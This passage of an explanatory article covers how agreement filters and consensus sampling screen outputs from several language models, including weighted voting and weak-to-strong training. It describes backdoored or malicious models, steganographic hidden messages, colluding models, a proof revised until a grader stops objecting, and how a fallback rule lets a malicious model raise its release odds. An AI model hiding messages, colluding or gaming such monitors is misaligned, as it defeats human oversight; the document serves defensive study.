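# What oversight should do with correct answers that only one AI model can produce

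## How agreement filters treat an answer that only one model gives

A language model is a program that continues text, such as by writing an answer to a question. Developers and safety researchers sometimes put one question to several models and release an answer only if enough of them support it. This rule, called an agreement filter, acts as an overseer, meaning the person, model or procedure that decides whether anyone may use an output. Agreement filters catch many mistakes, but they also block correct answers that only one model in the group can find.

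Suppose three models, A, B and C, receive a hard counting problem of the kind found in doctoral qualifying exams. The correct count is 84. Model A, the strongest of the three, answers 84 and gives a two-page proof. Models B and C miss the same special case and both answer 72. Here 84 is a lone answer, meaning an output that only one model in a group produces, whether it is right or wrong. Whoever runs the filter does not know the correct count and sees one 84 and two 72s.

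### Votes and probabilities

A model can give different answers to the same question. It writes in tokens, which are short pieces of words or numbers, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. If Model A gives "8" a probability of 0.8 and then "4" a probability of 0.875, its probability of answering 84 is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. Sampling means drawing an output at random according to these probabilities, so the same model can answer 84 now and 72 a minute later.

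The simplest agreement filters take one output from each model and count the matching answers. Under plurality voting, the most common answer wins, however few votes it has. Under majority voting, an answer needs more than half the votes. Both rules release 72 in the example. Unanimity requires every model to give the same answer, so here the filter abstains, meaning it returns no answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) states the general case for five models as a "t-of-5" rule, under which the group answers when at least t members agree and abstains otherwise. At any threshold, 84 stays blocked as long as it has one vote and 72 has two.

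A stricter threshold makes the released answers more reliable and leaves more questions unanswered. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, measured this with 50 copies of one model on multiplication problems. As they tightened the threshold, the share of released answers that were correct rose from 61% to 88%. They also proved that a tighter threshold can never raise the share of all questions that the group answers correctly, because it only removes answers, including correct ones. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used four models from different developers. The four agreed on 85% of 500 competition mathematics problems and were right in 99.5% of those cases. Accepting three votes out of four raised the share answered to 94% and lowered accuracy to 98.5%. On graduate-level science questions, even unanimity, the strictest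 possible threshold, gave correct answers only 76.9% of the time, because the models shared some misconceptions.

Counting votes ignores how close a model came to giving some other answer. Probability-based agreement uses that information. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, reason that if one model writes an output and a second model would have written it with nearly the same probability, releasing it is justified even if the first model is malicious. Their consensus sampling algorithm builds on this idea. How well such a filter works depends on overlap, the probability mass that several models place on the same outputs. To calculate it, take for each output the smallest probability that any of the models gives it, and add these up. The result runs from 0, when the models share no output, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose the three models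 have these probabilities:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 72 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimum rule that takes the lowest probability any model gives each option and rescales these to add up to 1. The paper applies the rule one token at a time, but the same arithmetic works for whole answers. Here the lowest probabilities add up to 0.32 (the overlap), so the correct answer gets 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 6%, although the strongest model gave it 70%. The paper's more lenient quorum rule takes, for each option, the largest probability that at least q models reach. With q = 2, the correct answer falls to about 3%, because B and C's agreement on wrong answers now counts without support from A.

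All these rules need a definition of "the same answer". This is easy for numbers, but long texts almost never match exactly, so requiring an exact match would make nearly every output a lone answer. Liu treats two programs as agreeing if they give identical results on a shared set of inputs. When the whole panel agreed in this sense, the programs passed held-back tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. A stricter definition can miss agreement when models word the same thing differently. Narang and colleagues trained one model to introduce a closing joke with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:". The minimum rule kept the joke marker in 5 of 128 replies, but in 111 when similar wordings counted as agreement.

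### Why redundancy helps, and what it assumes

The case for asking several models comes from engineering, where replicated servers can keep a service reliable when some of them fail, even if nobody knows in advance which ones will. Similarly, if three models each err on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, two or more err on the same question only 2.8% of the time.

Software engineers tried the same approach under the name N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from one specification and the programs vote. The cost of paying several teams limited its use, though *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that language models could largely remove that cost. Keeping the programs' errors independent has been harder. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch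 decision program from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle passing through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller.

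Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs and let each trio vote, average failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a few very poor programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst trio failed on 419.

Replicas of a server are supposed to do exactly the same thing, so when one returns a different value, something has broken. AI models on a panel are not designed to be identical, and one may differ because it is better. If model A is right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers, models B and C are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 11% of questions and A alone on 5%. Liu also reports that voting does not beat the best member of a panel whose members are very unequal.

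Two measures describe what a panel loses in this way. Coverage is the share of questions that at least one model or sample in the group answers correctly. The oracle gap is coverage minus the accuracy of a voting or selection rule on the same answers. It is named for an imaginary oracle that always picks the correct answer if there is one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), coverage across 15 models was 98.4% and majority voting reached 84.3%, a gap of about 14 points.

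### Agreement in generation and agreement in judgement

Models B and C did not produce 84, but they might still approve it if they read it. An output's support can be measured by whether other models would have produced it (agreement in generation) or by whether they approve it after reading it (agreement in judgement). Liu's panel measures agreement in generation, because each model solves the problem without seeing the others' work. Other schemes measure agreement in judgement, using a panel of judges that read a finished answer and score it.

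Even a single model can be unlikely to generate an answer that it would judge valid. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) distinguishes two modes of a model. As a generator, it assigns a probability to each output y given the question x. As a validator, it takes x and y together and estimates the probability that y is valid. When a question has many valid answers, the generator has to divide its probability among them, so some become very unlikely outputs. The validator scores each answer separately, so it can approve them all.

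The two modes also differ in difficulty, since following a proof is often easier than inventing one. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 45 doctoral-level problems and, separately, to judge 888 proofs that human experts had already marked. The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, proved 2.2% of the doctoral problems but accepted 95.2% of the valid proofs it judged. The two sets of problems only partly overlap, but on the 31 doctoral problems they share, the model proved under 6% and accepted about 96% of the valid proofs. So B and C may well approve A's proof, and 84 would then pass a filter based on judgement after failing one based on generation.

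Their approval might not be worth much, though. The same model rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs, so its false acceptance rate (the share of bad outputs that a check lets through) was 61.3%. Two such judges whose errors were independent would both approve a bad proof about 38% of the time, and judges with the same blind spots would do so more often. Accuracy figures can hide this weakness. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *UQ* that o3, then a leading OpenAI model, answered 20% of a set of very hard questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. Most of those answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every one of them would have scored higher than 65%. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes how, in competition mathematics, a solver that keeps revising a proof in response to a grader's comments can end up with a flawed proof in which the grader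 no longer finds much wrong.

### Four explanations of a lone answer

In the example, only Model A answers 84, because it is more able than the others. Nobody could infer that from the count, because at least three other causes could produce the same one.

The most familiar reason that only one model gives an answer is ordinary error. If A had made a mistake while B and C solved the problem, the filter would again have received two matching answers and one that differed.

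Even when models are equally good, chance in sampling can lead only one of them to give a particular answer. With the probabilities in the table, three copies of Model A would produce exactly one 84 in about 19% of trials. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues found that copies of one model also gave different answers, and that the number of distinct answers grew as the arithmetic became harder. Drawing more samples can show that an answer was isolated by chance, but it helps much less against mistakes that a model makes consistently or deliberately.

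Safety researchers are most concerned that an answer only one model gives may be deliberately harmful. Kalai and colleagues write that "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". Someone may have poisoned the model's training data, or the model may pursue aims that its developers did not intend. If the task were to write a program, A's version might be the cleverest of the three and also contain a planted security hole.

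An agreement filter treats all four the same way, and a second experiment by Narang and colleagues shows the consequence. They trained each of four models to open replies with its own odd prefix, and trained three of them to end replies with a joke. The prefixes stood for harmful quirks, and the joke for a useful skill that one model lacked. Requiring all four models to agree removed every prefix and every joke. Requiring only three to agree brought the joke back in 104 of 128 replies and still kept the prefixes out. But they note that "agreement measures support, not correctness". When they applied the same quorum of three to models trained to give bad medical advice, harmful replies rose from 1 in 80 with one such model to 36 in 80 with three.

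How much to trust a lone answer therefore depends on more than the vote count. On the two-option questions above, with A right 95% of the time and the others 70%, A is correct in 78% of the cases where it stands alone. If A were also right only 70% of the time, the figure would be 30%. The figure varies among real panels too. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models debated each question for two rounds, and where the panel still split two to one, the lone model was right 25.5% of the time.

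### Three responses

An overseer who receives 84 from A and 72 from the others can do one of three things:

- discard the lone answer, so that the filter either abstains or releases 72;
- follow the stronger model and release 84, because A has the better record;
- escalate, which means sending an output that failed the agreement test to another check, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a human expert, instead of discarding it.

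People who favour different responses disagree partly about how often lone answers are right. If they almost never are, discarding them loses few correct answers. The case for escalation also depends on verification asymmetry, which is how much easier an answer is to check than to produce. Checking saves no effort if it is as hard as solving the problem again, and if the only available overseers are weaker than Model A, it is unclear whether they can judge its work at all. People also disagree about safety. A correct proof that the count is 84 is harmless, but a program can pass every test and still contain a back door.

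## The case for discarding lone answers

Some harmful outputs look exactly like harmless ones. A program can contain a security hole that no reviewer will find, and an ordinary picture of a horse can encode a stolen credit card number (steganography). Kalai and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that no human or AI, however capable, can reliably detect every such case by examining the output. An overseer who finds nothing wrong with Model A's lone answer may therefore have learned little about whether it is safe.

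The models' probabilities contain information that the output does not. Presenting the work in November 2025, Adam Kalai pointed out that a person cannot look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat. A generative model can calculate how likely it was to produce a given picture. If one model has hidden a message in a picture, the picture will usually be far more probable under that model than under the others. Kalai and colleagues therefore accept only outputs that several models could have generated. This means losing some superior answers, a loss they call "inherent" because the only model able to produce them may be malicious.

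Suppose Model A gives an answer a probability of 0.6, and Models B and C each give it a probability of one in a million. These probabilities could be the same whether the answer is a breakthrough or a back door, so a rule that uses only them can't block the back door without also blocking the breakthrough.

### How consensus sampling works

The method grew out of work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) splits the training data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half. It trains a model on each half and combines the two models with the minimum rule. In one example, each model reproduces a different copyrighted text half the time and otherwise draws on material both have learned. The combined model never reproduces either text. It loses little of value because the two original models are equally good and differ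 mainly in what they have memorised. If they differ in only 1% of their probability, the combined model stays within about 1% of both.

Kalai and colleagues extended this idea to models that may be malicious. Consensus sampling takes k models and two numbers chosen by the operator. The first, s, is how many of the models the operator assumes to be safe, without having to know which ones. The second, R, is the maximum number of attempts, and it also sets how much risk the operator tolerates. The algorithm runs as follows:

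1. Begin a loop of at most R rounds.
2. In each round, pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
3. Find the probability that every model gives y. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k values.
4. If y fails this test, go on to the next round.
5. If all R rounds fail, abstain.

The ratio in step 3 is 1 when all the models give y the same probability, and close to 0 when only one model would have written it. In the counting problem, where the correct answer is 84, setting s = 2 gives these values:

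| Answer | Average of two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of release once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (correct) | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.10 |
| 72 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.75 |

Model A's high probability for 84 doesn't make the algorithm more likely to release it. A's 0.70 makes 84 more likely to be drawn, but it also raises the average of all three models, which lowers a drawn 84's chance of release by the same factor. In each round, the probability of releasing an output is the average of its s lowest values, which is 0.025 for 84. These averages add up to 0.61 across all outputs, which is the chance that a round releases anything. With R = 4, the algorithm returns 84 about 4% of the time, returns a wrong answer about 94% of the time, and abstains the remaining 2%.

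### The safety guarantee

Let U be any set of unsafe outputs. Write p(U) for the probability that a given model produces something in U, and q(U) for the probability that consensus sampling releases something in U. Kalai and colleagues prove that

q(U) ≤ R × the average of p(U) over the s safest models,

where the safest models are those with the lowest p(U). The proof is short. Each round releases an output with a probability equal to the average of its s lowest values, so R rounds release it with at most R times that probability. At every output, the s lowest values add up to no more than the values from any fixed group of s models, and the s safest models are one such group. Adding up over all the outputs in U gives the bound.

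The inequality holds for every U, so the operator does not have to define harm in advance. It also holds however clever the remaining models are. If two of three models each plant a back door once in a billion programs and the third always does, then with R = 10 the algorithm releases a back door at most once in 100 million.

Multiplying by R matters much more when the safe models are not very safe. Adam Kalai gave the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. If a jailbreak works on each model 5% of the time, a factor of 10 gives a bound of 50%, which is close to useless. The method is better suited to harms that a well-behaved model would almost never cause. An attacker would generally need to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models to get it past the method, whereas many jailbreaks already work on models from several developers.

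The paper also lists the guarantee's limits. The guarantee offers no protection when all the models produce the same harmful output, and it provides no way to obtain s safe models. It covers one prompt at a time, so risk can build up over repeated requests.

### Abstention and overlap

Over R rounds, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round releases something. In the counting problem, Z is 0.61. If a majority of the models are safe, their overlap guarantees a minimum value of Z, whatever the other models do. With three models of which two are safe, Z is at least half the overlap between those two. If that overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This limit is 35% after 10 rounds and first falls below 1% after 44, when the safety bound is 44 times the safe models' own risk.

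Overlap can be tiny for long texts. Suppose two good writing models choose between two equally acceptable wordings at each of 20 points in a text. One model picks the first wording 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their overlap is 0.2 for a single choice but about 0.000008 for 20 independent choices. A malicious third model could then make consensus sampling with R = 10 abstain in more than 99.99% of cases.

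Real models may do better than this, because a model tends to continue the punctuation style it has seen in the first half of a text. Still, Kalai and colleagues report low overlap in the copyright experiments, even between models trained by identical methods. They expect more overlap where the form of the answer is tightly constrained, as with yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. They also suggest training models to aim for a shared "canonical" distribution of outputs, or having a small trusted model write the final text.

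The paper proves that consensus sampling is Pareto optimal, so any other sampling rule must either abstain more often or have a weaker worst-case guarantee. This result applies to rules that use only the models' probabilities, so it does not cover an overseer who can also check a proof or run a program.

### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available image model. They wrote 30 short prompts and set up three sources of images for each. Two were the ordinary model, and the third used a published steganographic method to hide a made-up 20-digit card number in normal-looking pictures. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of those pictures. They then ran consensus sampling with k = 3 and s = 2.

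| Method | Share of prompts with no image | Share with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three sources | 0 | 0.33 |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0 | 0 |

The paper calls this a sanity check, and the conditions were favourable. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the observed unsafe rate of zero extends to 12%. The steganographic source was easy to catch because it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture 0. Both safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. This made Z exactly 0.5, for which the predicted abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for the four values of R. The observed rates fit these predictions within sampling error. Models from different developers would overlap less,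 which would lead to more abstention. The experiment also had no prompt that one source could handle better than the others, so it does not measure how much ability is lost by filtering.

The same paper tested the algorithm in a simulation with three sources that produced strings of 64 binary digits. One safe source was uniformly random and the other was slightly biased towards ones. The unsafe source set between 1 and 16 of the digits to spell out a secret. The uniform source would spell a one-digit secret by chance half the time, and a 16-digit secret once in 65,536 strings. Over 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed long secrets strongly and very short ones only a little. It suppressed an output more strongly the more rarely the safe sources produced it, and correct answers can be as rare as long secrets.

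### What the guarantee costs in capability

Nothing in the proof requires the outputs in U to be bad. Let G be the set of correct answers to a hard question. The same inequality gives

q(G) ≤ R × the average of the s lowest values of p(G).

Suppose model A answers the question correctly with probability 0.6, and models B and C each do so with probability 0.000001. With s = 2 and R = 10, the filtered group gives the correct answer with probability at most 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001. Any other rule with the same guarantee for every set of outputs would have the same upper limit.

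Raising R, the number of rounds, may not help much. As R grows, the algorithm stops abstaining, and the probability of each output approaches the average of its s lowest values divided by Z. If the models agree on enough wrong answers to make Z equal to 0.5, the probability of the correct answer cannot exceed two in a million at any R. More rounds can help if the models agree on almost nothing else, but a 50% chance of the correct answer would still take at least 500,000 rounds, and the bound on every harmful output would be 50,000 times looser than at R = 10.

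Now let B and C each find the correct answer with probability 0.05. The bound rises to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the actual result depends on what the models do the rest of the time. If no two models ever give the same wrong answer, Z is 0.05, and the algorithm returns the correct answer 40% of the time and abstains the other 60%. But if B and C share a misconception, they might put their remaining 0.95 on a single wrong answer. If A puts its remaining 0.4 there too, the two lowest values for that answer average 0.675, so Z is 0.725. The algorithm then returns the wrong answer 93% of the time and the correct one 7% of the time.

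The loss is therefore greatest for answers that the weaker models almost never produce. It can be modest for answers they find occasionally, provided they do not agree on a wrong one. This also explains why the original copyright method loses so little, since its two models learn from similar halves of one dataset and neither is much more able than the other.

Kalai and colleagues describe a looser version that would let more lone answers through. It multiplies every chance of release by 2^L, capped at 1, where the operator chooses L. In the one-in-a-million example, the original algorithm releases the correct answer about 5 times in a million when A draws it. With L = 17, this rises to 66%. The safety bound becomes about 131,000 times weaker. That may be acceptable if the safe models plant back doors with a probability of, say, one in 10^15, because with R = 10 the bound would still be about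 one in a billion. However, no realistic amount of testing could confirm a rate that low, so the operator would have to assume it.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG example

Kalai and colleagues cite a case from cryptography to show that a lone genius can be malicious. Dual_EC_DRBG is a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random secret into a long stream of numbers for uses such as encryption keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in 2006. Kalai and colleagues write that it looked like "the most elegant and well-designed option at the time", and that the public learned only years later that it contained a back door made by the National Security Agency (NSA).

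The back door involves two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step, the generator multiplies its current secret number by Q to make an output and by P to make the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = d × Q can multiply a recovered output point by d to get the next secret number, and then compute all later outputs. In August 2007, the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose P and Q could have known d. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, explained that 32 bytes of output would be enough to predict the rest.

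Few cryptographers at the time thought the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG was brilliant. Schneier called it "slow, badly designed" and wrote that it was in the NIST standard only because the NSA had championed it. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe it as thousands of times slower than the alternatives and report that two groups of researchers had shown its output to be biased before NIST issued the standard. Supporters justified the slowness by claiming "increased assurance". When NIST formally removed the generator in 2015, it continued to recommend the other three in the same document. Users lost almost nothing by giving up Dual_EC_DRBG, because those three did the same job faster, but someone who discards the only correct proof has no replacement for it.

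The episode better supports the claim that inspection can fail to settle whether something is harmful. Experts could prove that a back door was possible, but not that anyone held the key. NIST told Schneier that it had "no evidence" of this and kept the generator in the standard. At least one person responsible for the document also relied on the agency that had supplied the algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues quote an internal draft in which the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for someone such as "one of the NSA guys" to review a section. Strong public evidence of intent came only in 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked NSA memos.

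A filter that requires agreement in generation would have rejected every honest choice of Q along with the dishonest ones, because two designers who each pick a point at random will not pick the same one. The usual solution is to derive such constants by a public procedure that anyone can repeat. Bernstein and colleagues reproduce a 2004 email to Kelsey from Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop. Johnson wrote that Q could have been generated in a similar way but that the NSA had blocked the idea. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for a canonical distribution would do something similar for AI models. If honest models all aimed for the same outputs, they would agree more often, and a dishonest one would be easier to notice.

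### Removing abstention

An agreement filter that often abstains is of limited use for everyday work. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, consider abstention unacceptable for tasks such as programming and medical diagnosis. They propose Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It begins with the same R rounds but stores every rejected candidate along with its chance of release. If all the rounds fail, a fallback rule takes over:

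1. Keep the candidates with the highest chances of release, up to s of them (or all R, if R is smaller than s).
2. For each one, add up the n − s highest probabilities that the models give it, where n is the number of models.
3. Release the candidate with the largest total.

Their risk bound has two parts:

q(U) ≤ R × μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U).

Here μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models, and ρ(U) is the probability that the fallback returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues call the second part negligible because Z is greater than 0 and R can grow, but that does not follow if Z is very small. With R = 10, the factor (1 − Z)^R is 0.001 when Z is 0.5, but 0.35 when Z is 0.1 and 0.90 when Z is 0.01. When Z is one in a million, almost every case goes to the fallback. The operator cannot add rounds indefinitely, because the stated guarantee requires R to be no larger than the number of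 models. For Z = 0.01, it would take 1,375 rounds, and at least as many models, to bring the factor below one in a million.

Cui and colleagues compared the two methods in 8,000 simulated runs per experiment. They based the safe models on the output probabilities of three small models from the Qwen family, and made the unsafe models by altering those probabilities. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs that end with a response from a safe model, so an abstention counts against a method just as an unsafe response does. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of responses that came from unsafe models:

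| Setting | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% |
| Unsafe models in the minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.88% | 0% | 17.12% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.90% | 0% | 32.10% |

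Reliable Consensus Sampling released far more responses from safe models than the original Consensus Sampling did, and these made up a larger share of its output. It also released about twice as many responses from unsafe models. An operator who mainly wants useful answers would prefer it, but one who fears a single planted back door much more than a missing answer would do better with the original.

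The fallback matters most when the models barely overlap. Suppose there are three models, with s = 2 and R = 2. Model A gives one output a probability of 0.6, and B and C each give it one in a million. B and C spread the rest of their probability over outputs that no other model would write, and give none of them as much as 0.6. Almost every candidate then fails the normal test. The fallback keeps both candidates, because its shortlist has two places. Since n − s is 1, it scores each candidate by the highest probability that any single model gives it. A's output scores 0.6, so the fallback releases it whenever the algorithm has drawn it. The algorithm draws it with probability 0.2 in each of the two rounds, so it is released 36% of the time. Picking one model at random and using its output would release it 20% of the time, and consensus sampling would do so at most twice in a million.

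The fallback releases A's output just as often when it is a back door as when it is a correct proof that consensus sampling would have lost. A malicious model can raise the chance of release to 56% by putting all its probability on one harmful output. With nine models, four of which collude on the same harmful output, and with s = 5 and R = 5, the chance reaches 95%.

When R is larger than s, the shortlist drops some candidates, which can help by excluding the back door if the safe models give each other's outputs slightly more support than they give it. But when overlap is close to zero, the ranking depends on tiny differences between very small probabilities. The fallback chooses the remaining candidate that a single model, or a small group of models, supports most strongly.

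## The case for following the stronger model against the majority

Operators often know how often each model gives correct answers, but neither vote counts nor consensus sampling use this information. In the earlier example, Model A is right on 95% of two-option questions and the others on 70%. Matching A's accuracy takes a simple majority vote among 15 of the weaker models, assuming their errors are independent. Yet if every model has an equal vote, two weaker models are enough to overrule A. People who favour following the stronger model argue that equal voting wastes information, and that a lone answer from A can deserve more trust than an answer that several weaker models support.

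### Weighting votes by accuracy

Researchers in economics and political science worked out the best weights in the 1980s. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), considered groups whose members share a goal but differ in how well they judge the way to reach it, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, studied the same problem. The basic result covers a choice between two options that are equally likely to be right beforehand. If members err independently and the group knows each member's accuracy, it is right most often when a member with accuracy p has a vote of weight

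w = log(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the member is right, so this weight is the member's log-odds. At 95% accuracy, the odds are 19 to 1 and the weight (using natural logarithms) is 2.94. At 70%, the weight is 0.85. The group adds the weights behind each option and picks the option with the larger total.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013) show in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* why no other rule can do better. Suppose A answers yes and three 70% models answer no. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of getting these votes is 0.95 × 0.3³, or about 0.026. If it is no, the probability is 0.05 × 0.7³, or about 0.017. Yes is therefore the better choice, and A is right in 60% of such cases. Making the same comparison for every possible set of votes gives the rule, because taking logarithms turns the products of independent probabilities into sums of weights.

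| Number of 70% models opposing A | Their total weight | A's weight | Chance that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.94 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 2.94 | 78% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.94 | 60% |
| 4 | 3.39 | 2.94 | 39% |

Suppose model A is right 95% of the time and three other models are each right 70% of the time. The best voting rule for this panel follows A on every question. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that with two experts who are both right more than half the time, the best rule is exactly as accurate as the better expert. If a fourth 70% model joins A's panel, the best rule overrules A when all four others oppose it, which raises accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4%. A simple majority of the same five models would be right 90.3% of the time.

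Under the formula, the strongest member does not always outweigh the others. Model A would need an accuracy of at least 84.5% to outweigh two 70% models and 92.7% to outweigh three. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out when the best procedure is the "democratic simple majority rule", the "elitist expert rule", or something in between.

### Estimating accuracy from a test

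In practice an operator has to estimate each model's accuracy from test questions. If A answers 190 out of 200 correctly, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 91% to 97%. At 91% its weight would be 2.31, and three 70% models would outweigh it. At 97% its weight would be 3.48, and it would overrule four 70% models. A model that makes no mistakes on a short test gets an infinite weight, so it would overrule any number of others.

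Berend and Kontorovich note that when accuracies have to be estimated, no rule is best for all their possible values. For small tests they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This gives A a weight of 0.45 and each 70% model 0.20, so A still outweighs two opponents but loses to three. These weights, they add, cannot exploit a single highly competent expert as log-odds can. An operator with little test data who uses them loses some of A's advantage but is better protected against overrating A.

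### When models share mistakes

Independence matters even more when a question has many possible answers. Suppose there are ten options, and each model's errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. Two models would then rarely choose the same wrong answer. If two models that are each 70% accurate agree against A, which is 95% accurate, A has only a 28% chance of being right.

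But if the two weaker models always make the same mistakes, they count as one model, and A is right 89% of the time. The counting problem is closer to this second scenario, because B and C miss the same special case. Much of the argument for following A on open-ended questions therefore depends on the weaker models making the same mistakes.

Real models share many errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested 12 models on true-or-false versions of medical exam questions. They treat each model's performance as a mix of difficulty that affects all the models and luck that affects only that one. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common difficulty. It averaged 0.55 over all pairs of models and was higher, about 0.7 to 0.8, for pairs from the same family.

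This puts a limit on what a large panel can achieve. If all its members have accuracy a and every pair has correlation ρ, then even with the best possible voting rule and unlimited members, the error rate cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For models that are 70% accurate with a correlation of 0.55, this floor is 24%. Fifteen such models with independent errors would match A's error rate of 5%, but at this correlation no number of them would come close.

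Correlation also affects which models an operator should put on a panel. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. For correlated models they propose choosing members one at a time:

1. Start with the model whose answers give the most information about the correct answer.
2. Add the model that gives the most further information, given the answers of those already chosen.
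3. Repeat until the panel reaches its size limit.

A new model usually adds more information if it is accurate, and less if its answers repeat the panel's. But correlated errors can help if they follow a pattern that reveals when the panel is likely to be wrong.

Choosing by accuracy alone filled the first four places on the medical panel with OpenAI models. The information method also began with OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added strong models from three other developers. Its five-member panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the panel chosen by accuracy. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so even the better panel improved on its best member by only about half a percentage point. Another method, which penalised similar answers without considering how errors were related, added models that were 66% and 67% accurate and levelled off at an error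 rate of around 17.3%.

The information method also needs many marked questions. Twelve models can give 4,096 combinations of yes and no, and the researchers had about 6,700 marked examples for estimating what each combination meant. Many combinations were rare or absent, and error rates rose again when the panels became large.

### Training a strong model on weaker labels

All these methods need someone who can mark enough of A's answers to establish that A is better. If A becomes more capable than anyone available to mark its work, the labels used to train and test it will contain mistakes that A would not make. A strong model trained on such labels might copy the mistakes, but in some experiments strong models have become more accurate than the supervisor that produced the labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

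Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this experiment at OpenAI as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI. They used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, and use it to label new examples.
2. Train a large model (the student) on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones.
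3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to measure what it could have achieved.

They report the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one of the smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A newer model reached 64.2% when trained on those labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, a PGR of about 0.42.

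On 22 language classification datasets, students trained in the ordinary way recovered at least a fifth of the gap, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but near zero with the weakest supervisors. Some chess students did worse than the same model with no extra training. Students did worst as reward models, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Reward models predict which of two responses people will prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots.

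Students did copy some of their supervisors' errors, although larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that lets a student hold to a confident disagreement:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂).

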